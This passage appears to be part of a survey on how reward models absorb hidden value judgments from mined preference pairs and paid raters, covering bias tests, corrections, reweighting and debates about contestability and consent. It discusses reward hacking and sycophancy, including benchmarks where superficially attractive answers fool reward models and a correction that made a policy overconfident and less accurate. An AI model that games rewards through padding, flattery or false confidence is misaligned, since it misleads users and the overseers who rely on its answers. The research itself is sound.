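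The researchers also compared the models with people's choices on EloEverything, a website where visitors pick which of two things they rank higher. The models' agreement with the website's ranking averaged 0.29 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and their agreement with one another was 0.55. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd of roughly 7,500 items, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The visitors aren't a representative sample and saw pictures with the items, but this gap is too large to dismiss as a difference in taste.

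Changing the question to "the worst thing ever" raised the scores of negative words, as it should. A few answers, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both questions, so the new ranking wasn't an exact reversal of the old one. Nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones when the question asked for the best thing, and five showed the opposite pattern when it asked for the worst. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking raters only which answer is better may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers. This is speculative, since asking which answer is worse would produce the same data unless the wording changed the rater's choice.

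Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After adjusting for how positive each word was, this held in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Word frequency has little to do with quality, so the researchers suspect that the effect comes from pretraining.

Scoring one-word answers can reveal a preference nobody thought to look for, but not its source. Developers seldom document their training data well enough for an outsider to trace a low score to particular preference pairs.

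### Feature imprints

An earlier test used full conversations. In 2024, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, in *SEAL*, examined a reward model trained on Anthropic's 160,800 human comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the targets, and the other 17 were "spoilers", such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which the model might learn to reward by accident. They then fitted the scores to the features:

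$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_f \beta_f\, t_f + \varepsilon$$

Here $t_f$ is 1 if text $t$ has feature $f$ and 0 if not, and $\alpha_i$ accounts for whatever the two texts in pair $i$ share. The feature's imprint, $\beta_f$, is how many points higher texts with the feature score than texts without it when the other features are equal.

The researchers also had an earlier version of the reward model, trained only on other datasets. Adding Anthropic's comparisons to the training data raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and reduced that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The model agreed with the human choice on 74% of pairs, up from 57%, although it switched from agreeing to disagreeing on 8% of all pairs. On the pairs where both versions disagreed with the human choice, GPT-4 Turbo's labels mostly did not support that choice either, so some of those human choices may be mistaken.

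An imprint is still a correlation, so eloquence could get the credit for something outside the 19 features, such as good organisation.

### Changing one attribute at a time

A more direct test is to change one attribute of a text and see how the score changes. A language model can do the rewriting, with an instruction such as "make this review positive and change nothing else", but it usually changes other attributes too.

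In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) use film reviews to show the problem. They took reviews that began with a vowel, added typos to 30% of the words, and asked GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews so that they began with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, without being asked. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, so starting with a vowel seemed to lower the score by two points, when the typos were the real cause.

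Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. The second rewrite restores the attribute, and the test compares the two rewrites and ignores the original. If $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ is text $y$ rewritten without the attribute and $\text{Re}(y, 1)$ is the text rewritten with it, the estimated effect for a text that has the attribute is

$$r\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

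In the example, the second rewrite began with a vowel again, had no typos and scored −5.6. The estimated effect was therefore zero, as it should be. Across the whole experiment, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero even as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero.

Reber and colleagues proved that the method works under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the attribute, and their effect on the score must add to the attribute's effect without interacting with it. A rewriter that corrects typos in both cases meets the first assumption. But if it lengthens an answer when adding a joke and shortens it when removing one, it violates that assumption, so the estimated reward for the joke would include some reward for length.

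On several leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller with the double rewrite than with a simple comparison of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues conclude that the models' well-known "length bias" may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. This helps diagnose the bias, but a developer who uses best-of-N selection may still end up with longer answers. If long answers score higher because they contain more examples, the reward model will keep selecting them even though it doesn't reward length itself.

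Rewriting answers can also test explanations that a program proposes. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to read two answers and describe what made one score higher, without a list of features to choose from. To test a description, another model added the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Both scores moved in the predicted direction for only 38% to 48% of the descriptions, depending on the models, so most descriptions were wrong or at least unconfirmed, even if they sounded right. GPT-4o's descriptions did worse, at 35% to 38%.

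### Training with and without the mined pairs

None of these tests shows whether a preference came from the mined pairs or from the starting model. To check this, the developer can train two reward models from the same starting model, with the same purpose-made pairs and settings, and add the mined pairs to only one of them. Suppose the rewriting test shows that a joke adds 0.50 points with the mined pairs and 0.35 without them. The mined pairs then account for only 0.15 of the 0.50 points. Scores from different models can be on different scales, so before comparing them the developer should divide each model's scores by their spread on a common set of texts.

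To make the comparison more reliable, the developer could train a third model on the same mined pairs with randomly assigned preference labels, since training on millions of forum posts might change a model regardless of their labels. The developer should also repeat each run with different random seeds, because two reward models can score similarly on a benchmark even when one favours longer text and the other shorter.

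Revel and colleagues came close to this design when they compared a reward model before and after one dataset was added, although that dataset consisted of human comparisons. *One Bias After Another* (2026) instead compares reward models that share a training pipeline but start from different language models. That design shows how much a bias depends on the starting model, while the control described here shows how much it depends on the pairs.

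### Pairs that cancel an unwanted feature

Once a test finds an unwanted preference for a feature, the most direct correction is to add pairs in which the response with that feature loses. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They first measured each preference with double rewrites and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. The choices of four reward models trained on the Skywork pairs differed from the judges' majority choice in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness.

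The training data favoured jargon only slightly. When only one answer in a pair used jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time, which would earn jargon a reward of about 0.18 points. As in the formatting tests, a reward this small can still decide nearly every test pair.

To correct the preferences, the researchers took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. Further training on these pairs reduced the average disagreement with the judges to 32.5% and barely changed the RewardBench score. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had favoured lists and sycophancy no more than people did, so the correction made them favour these features too little.

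A simple example shows how easily a correction can overshoot. Suppose 1,000 pairs each compare an answer with jargon to one without, and the answer with jargon is preferred in 544 of them. Adding 88 pairs in which it is rejected would bring the reward for jargon to zero. Adding 500 would bring it to −0.56, about three times as large as the original preference and in the opposite direction. The right number to add depends on how much people like jargon, so the correction requires human judgments about jargon, which the heuristic did not use.

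He and colleagues used their explanations to choose what to correct. From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, they identified six suspicious behaviours, including padding, restating the user's details and sounding more decisive than the evidence warrants. They then used GPT-4o to add such behaviours to rejected answers. As a control, they gave the same reward models an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficially attractive answers can fool a reward model.

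| Reward model | Before | With ordinary pairs | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

The targeted pairs did best each time, but ordinary pairs alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. Without that control, all of the improvement would have seemed to come from the correction.

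The sixth behaviour on the list was stating uncertainty as a precise figure, which He and colleagues suspect makes an answer look more credible than it is. The concern is fair for invented figures, but a reward model trained to reject such statements could also learn to penalise accurate ones. Deciding which features count as superficial can therefore introduce a new value judgment.

### When a correction moves the problem

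Removing one preference can also strengthen the effect of another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning and subtracted points for each token in its answers. With the largest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. Stated confidence probably rose because dropping qualifications is an easy way to shorten an answer.

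A developer who had checked only length would have called this a success, as would one who used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, because that score didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of texts can rule out such a failure, even if the developer knows the true quality of every text in the set. They constructed four cases with the same reward model, correction and test texts, but different starting policies. The test results were identical, yet the correction succeeded in one case, succeeded with a side effect in another, shifted the problem to a different feature in a third and only did harm in the fourth. The outcome depended on what each policy would write after training, which the test texts didn't cover.

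The way to test a corrected reward model is to use it for best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two different starting policies, and then measure the answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. They surveyed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. Their own test covers only the features someone chooses to measure.

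This limit is tighter for corrections that use a fixed list of features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts a finished reward model for five features of style, such as length, exclamation marks and bold text. A program can count all of these more easily than it can measure condescension or a preference for whatever the forum's members already believe.

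### Learning how much each pair should count

Instead of naming unwanted features, a developer can collect a small set of trusted pairs and let an algorithm decide how much each of the other pairs should count. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, published such a method in October 2026. It gives each training pair $i$ a weight $w_i$, so the total loss is

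$$L^w(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, \ell_i(\theta)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the Bradley-Terry loss for the pair and $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters. The weights come from a repeated procedure:

1. Give every pair a weight of 1 and train the reward model for a number of steps.
2. Measure its loss on the trusted pairs, called the target set.
3. Work backwards through the training steps to calculate how a slightly larger weight on each pair would have changed that loss.
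4. Raise the weights of pairs that would have lowered the loss, reduce the others, but never below zero, and continue training.

The researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 155,577 votes from Chatbot Arena. The target set had 6,796 pairs about science, mathematics and programming, marked by qualified people or checked by programs. On another 6,796 such pairs, the loss fell from 0.663 when the votes had equal weights to 0.557 when the weights were learned. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned very little from the votes that helped with these questions. The two losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 52% and 57% for the correct choice.

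Learned weights also helped with unreliable marks. When the researchers mixed in up to 10,000 pairs that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, learned weights almost always restored the lost performance. They also added 110,000 pairs marked by Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 human votes. The mixture did worse than the human votes alone with equal weights, but better than either source with learned weights.

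The method needed at least four complete training runs before it offered a better trade-off between computation and accuracy than simpler ways of selecting data. A developer can reduce the computation by learning the weights on a small model, since weights learned this way also improved models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another version learns a rule that calculates a pair's weight from its text, so it can weight new pairs without repeating the procedure.

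Reweighting pairs can change a dataset's preferences without relabelling any of them. If jokes win 600 of 1,000 pairs and the algorithm halves the weight of those 600, they count as 300 against 400, and the reward for a joke falls from 0.41 points to −0.29. But reweighting can't do this when nearly all the pairs agree, as with Arena's votes against refusals. The algorithm could reduce those pairs' weights to zero, but that would leave the reward model with no evidence about refusals, whereas relabelling the pairs taught it something. A weight also applies to a whole pair, so if an edit corrects a date and softens a claim, the algorithm can't keep the correction and discard the softening.

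Driss and colleagues present their method as a way to reduce subjective decisions about which data are good. The developer no longer has to judge each pair, but the target set now determines what counts as good. Legal experts and tenants might choose different answers to the question about the scuffed wall, and the same forum votes would then get different weights. The target set is small enough for people to read and dispute, which is an advantage over millions of unexplained votes, but it offers no guidance on subjects it doesn't cover.

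### Postponing the judgment

Another approach is to avoid marking either text as better until a late stage. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) started with 400,000 pairs of answers and hid the marks. They trained a language model to write both answers given the prompt:

$$L_{\text{pre}} = -\log \pi\left([y_a, y_b] \mid x\right)$$

The order of the answers doesn't matter, and the researchers suggest swapping them to get more varied examples. The loss therefore doesn't favour either answer. The model learned which answer was better only in a later stage, from marked pairs. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the full method scored 11.0 points higher on RewardBench than an ordinary reward model trained on the same preference dataset, and 5.1 points higher than a language model trained to name the better answer without the earlier stage. The unmarked pairs don't account for all of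 the improvement, because the later stage also used label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions and which the researchers found critical.

Dou and colleagues' method, POLAR, teaches a reward model to tell policies apart. For each prompt $x$, one policy writes two answers, $a$ and $a'$, and a different policy writes $b$. The loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, a, a') - r(x, a, b)\big)$$

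where $r(x, a, a')$ scores how well $a'$ matches the reference answer $a$. Afterwards, people rank three answers from one policy. The best becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. During reinforcement learning, it compares the policy's answers with reference answers that people or strong models have supplied.

Dou and colleagues call the first stage "criterion-agnostic". They argue that no single criterion could serve every purpose, because every criterion has an opposite that reverses the ranking. Their 7-billion-parameter reward model chose the preferred answer in 81.0% of science and mathematics comparisons, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier models, and in 85.5% of creative writing comparisons, compared with 57.9%. Training Llama-3.1-8B with it raised the average score on 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%. Some of the improvement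 may come from the reference answer their model uses, which an ordinary reward model doesn't have.

Postponing the judgment removes one problem with mined pairs, since neither method relies on a vote or a later date to mean "better". But POLAR still needs a rule for what counts as a difference, and it treats two texts as different if different models wrote them. Suppose one model answers a medical question twice in plain paragraphs, once with the right dose and once with the wrong one, while another model gives the right dose in a list. If the correct paragraph is the reference, the first stage treats the paragraph with the wrong dose as the better match because the same model wrote it. Training on human rankings then has to teach the reward model that the dose matters more than the format.

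GRAM makes a weaker assumption, because its first stage doesn't score anything. The choice of prompts and of the models that wrote the answers determines which preferences the reward model can measure. The labelled pairs then determine which of those preferences it expresses, and these pairs can also contain hidden value judgments. If the best-ranked answers in a small labelled set also happen to be the most confident, a model that has already learned to recognise confidence may need only a few examples to start rewarding it.

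## Whether unstated judgments are worse than those of paid raters

Correcting a reward model means deciding what it should have rewarded, and that takes human judgment. A developer might therefore prefer to pay raters from the start. But raters have values too, so finding hidden value judgments in mined pairs doesn't show that these pairs are worse than rated ones. One argument that they are worse concerns people's chance to object:

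1. Training on preferences settles contested questions of value.
2. The people affected should be able to see how those questions were settled, and to dispute it.
3. A heuristic states no criterion for "better" and names no judge.
4. A judgment without a criterion or a judge is harder to dispute.
5. Mined pairs are therefore harder to dispute than rated ones, and in that respect worse.

The claim about what people should be able to do is moral, and the other premises are empirical. The conclusion also depends on one more empirical claim, that outsiders can find the criterion and the judge behind paid ratings.

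### Which questions the pairs settle

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they feel tired and can't concentrate. One answer accurately explains the possible causes, another advises them to see a doctor, and a third reassures them. Anyone who marks one of these answers as better than the others has put accuracy, caution or reassurance above the other two. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call the freedom to make this choice "alignment discretion", by analogy with the discretion judges have when legal principles conflict.

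To measure it, they took 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair followed each principle better, if either did. In two safety datasets that people had rated, the principles favoured different answers in 15% to 20% of pairs. Buyl and colleagues then gave each principle $c$ a weight $w_c$, fitted so that the chance of the raters siding with $c$ against a conflicting principle $c'$ is

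$$P(c \text{ wins over } c') = \sigma(w_c - w_{c'})$$

The Bradley-Terry formula can be applied to principles instead of texts, so that a principle whose weight is one point higher than another's wins 73% of the conflicts between them. In Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, rejecting conspiracy theories and avoiding racism and sexism had some of the highest weights, while helpfulness, obedience and free speech had some of the lowest. The calculation needs only the texts and the marks, so a developer could also apply it to votes.

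A minority of preference pairs take sides on contested questions. Saying that any one dataset settles those questions is a little strong, since later training can override its effect.

### Who is owed a say

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment as a question of governance: whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed. If so, the people who lose out have a claim to be heard. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), this means in practice that people need to know how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy. It cites research suggesting that people accept decisions more readily when they have a voice and get intelligible explanations. But people can accept an unfair decision or reject a fair one, so this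 research doesn't establish that those who lose out have a claim to be heard.

The premise is also more convincing for some subjects than for others. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that a company may choose its model's tone without consulting anyone, because outsiders have no standing in the matter, but should seek binding public input on politically controversial answers. On this view, a hidden preference for parental authority might wrong people, though a hidden preference for exclamation marks does not.

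*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision as incorrect from recourse, where someone accepts the decision as correct and tries to get a different result. A tenant who rewords a question until the model stops joking works around the preference for jokes without disputing it. This is closer to recourse, and it leaves the preference in place for the next tenant.

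### How much outsiders know about paid raters

The most direct warning about removing people from this process comes from *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that replacing human annotators with synthetic data and model judges could close off other ways of contesting the values in AI models. The paper reviews 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024, selected from 576 that cite four influential works, including the 2021 study of preference model pre-training.

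The warning doesn't mention mined pairs, and the audit didn't test whether removing annotators makes disputes harder. Extending the warning to votes and edits is reasonable, since these also remove the person who compares two texts for training. But the audit's findings suggest that paid ratings are less open than the argument requires. In 79% of the papers, the researchers neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. About 91% referred to no specific group whose values a model should follow. Only 29 papers gave the number of raters, which was usually below 100.

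These percentages are approximate. The auditors agreed with one another 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but only 64% of the time on the size of the rater pool, which is barely better than chance. They also report that 77% of the papers with human raters left out the number of raters. That can't be right if 29 papers gave it, because there would have to be 126 papers with human raters. Some alignment research does consider society. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) classified 497 alignment papers by title and abstract and found that 291 addressed social aspects, although a paper can do that without saying whose values it used.

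Lambert notes that outsiders normally never see the instructions companies give their raters, and that OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions but later deleted them, though he recovered a copy. The InstructGPT raters were also less independent than their number suggests. Coyne recounts that OpenAI's researchers selected them partly for agreeing with the researchers' own rankings, with a soft threshold of 75%, and said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried public deliberation about values, but neither has fully incorporated the results into its models.

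### How reliable the raters are

Even a published criterion would not fully explain the raters' choices. Buyl and colleagues found that when all the relevant principles favoured one answer, raters chose the other in 28.9% of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the figure was 14% to 20%, depending on what the raters were judging. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh, because the raters had not been working from the study's 21 principles and any mistake GPT-4o made in applying them counts against the raters.

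Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found raters contradicting themselves. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two near-identical requests for help sabotaging a reactor's safety systems. In the dataset with the second example, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

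If inconsistent raters are also more lenient, their errors won't average out. But part of this pattern may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything at 95 has little room to be inconsistent. The raters also scored single items, and choosing the better of two answers may be easier.

Raters' unreliability weakens the case for paying them, but it doesn't make a vote count easier to dispute. Someone who has the raters' guideline can argue that a pair is marked wrongly, for example because the guideline puts truth first and the chosen answer is false. Under an upvote rule, if the joke about the scuffed wall got more votes, it was marked correctly, and a critic can only object to the rule itself.

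### Many people acting for their own reasons

Votes and edits come from far more people than most rater pools contain, and these people were not trying to satisfy a company. A forum reader can also scroll past a comment they have no opinion about, whereas a paid rater has to give the greeting some score. This is an advantage, although earlier votes influence later ones, so the votes are not fully independent.

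Whether the voters have a right to decide because there are many of them is a separate question. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or about a community's views, or hold some authority of their own. According to Coyne, a lone rater has no such authority, but a random or representative group could have it if the developer agreed to be bound by its choices.

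Coyne doesn't discuss forum votes, but the distinction helps show what they can be used for. Voters can't be extending the judgments of designers they have never heard of. They are not a representative sample of the people who will use the model, and no developer has agreed to be bound by their votes. Their votes can still be evidence of what a community likes, which is useful for questions such as whether an expression offends people. For such evidence, Coyne recommends keeping the proportions of people on each side, whereas a mined pair reduces a 60-to-40 vote to a single label. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, Coyne argues that evidence is the wrong basis and someone entitled to decide has to do so, so even millions of forum votes would not settle the question.

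Ordinary paid raters lack this authority too, so its absence is a disadvantage of mined pairs only when they are compared with a representative panel. It does undermine a developer's claim that "the community decided", since the developer chose the forum, the rule and the minimum margin. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents raters as independent while keeping control of the outcome, and developers can use votes in the same way. The claim that a heuristic names no judge is therefore only partly right, because although nobody can explain why one text in a particular pair is better, someone can explain why the developer used that rule.

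Self-consistency gets no support from any of this, since no people vote. The nearest thing to a judge is the model itself.

### Did the voters and editors agree to this?

Paid raters know they are judging texts for a company, whereas people who voted on a joke in 2015 could hardly have known that their votes would train a chatbot. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) reports interviews with people it calls reluctant data contributors, including volunteers in online communities, who would withdraw their data from AI training if they had enough information and a real choice. One described the situation as a choice between leaving the community and resigning oneself to the use of one's data. Interviews like these show that some contributors object, but not how many voters or editors do.

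Public licences address only part of the objection. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), a study of how people identify AI-written text, relied on Wikipedia's public revision histories, which carry open licences. Wikipedia's guidance also lets researchers analyse them without recruiting the editors. But permission to reuse or study an edit does not mean the editor agreed that it should count as a judgment about how an assistant ought to write.

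Researchers can ask for consent on a small scale. For its dataset of fan fiction, *FicSim* (2025) contacted each author individually, let authors withdraw, and promised not to train models on the stories. Nobody could do this for the 76 million votes on r/Jokes. Telling voters in advance would also weaken the case for treating votes as natural behaviour, because people who know they are training a model may vote with that in mind. Yet if voters do not know about this use, their consent is doubtful.

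### A rule that anyone can rerun

A heuristic is usually a few lines of code, so anyone with the same records can reproduce every label, change the rule and see which pairs flip, whereas a second group of raters may disagree with the first even under identical instructions. Wikipedia edits often come with a comment giving the editor's reason, which most rated pairs lack. Public data also lets outsiders check for hidden judgments, as they did in the audit that found Arena's votes against refusals.

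This works only where the records are public. Outsiders can't rerun a rule on ChatGPT's thumbs ratings or a company's translation logs. Reproducing the marks also doesn't show what they reward. "Prefer whatever more people voted for" is easy to understand, but it took a specialised audit to find that Reddit's votes favour answers without caveats. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) points out that many of the people affected lack the legal, technical and organisational resources to contest AI, and a tenant who gets a breezily confident answer probably lacks them too.

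The argument against mined pairs therefore holds only in some comparisons. Ratings are easier to dispute than votes when the guideline and the selection of raters are both public. When the guideline is secret, ratings may be harder to dispute than votes on a public forum, because outsiders can examine neither the criterion nor the raters. By the standard of *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, publishing either kind of data is not enough if nobody has to respond to objections.

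### Whether preferences are the right target

The comparison so far has assumed that a model should satisfy preferences, as long as somebody collects them properly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and circumstances, that preferences change, and that some are unacceptable as a guide to action. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. That is evidence of what users would enjoy, but it doesn't settle whether the model should generate them, and the copyright holders might reasonably have a veto.

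Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. They point out that rating already works partly like this. Someone who judges which answer is more helpful is applying a standard of helpfulness, not reporting a personal wish. People who vote or edit often apply standards too, but for other roles, such as those for a good comment in a thread, a properly sourced encyclopedia article, or a translation in the client's house style. If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right, a mined pair can mislead even when the rule is public and every voter has consented.

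Negotiated standards would still leave much to decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketch what a good assistant does, such as respecting a person's autonomy in hard choices, but leave society to decide the standards' final content. The agreed principles would also conflict in places, and different models would interpret them differently, as *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found.

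A trained model may not keep its raters' priorities. Buyl and colleagues compared how raters and models ranked the principles in Anthropic's harmlessness data. The reward models they trained on the ratings reversed the raters' order for 14% to 21% of the pairs of principles, and the language models trained with those reward models reversed it for 44% to 71%. The worst of these language models also went against unanimous principles more often than chance, so it may simply have handled the questions badly. Still, people who want to dispute a model's values need to examine its answers as well as the preference pairs used to train it.
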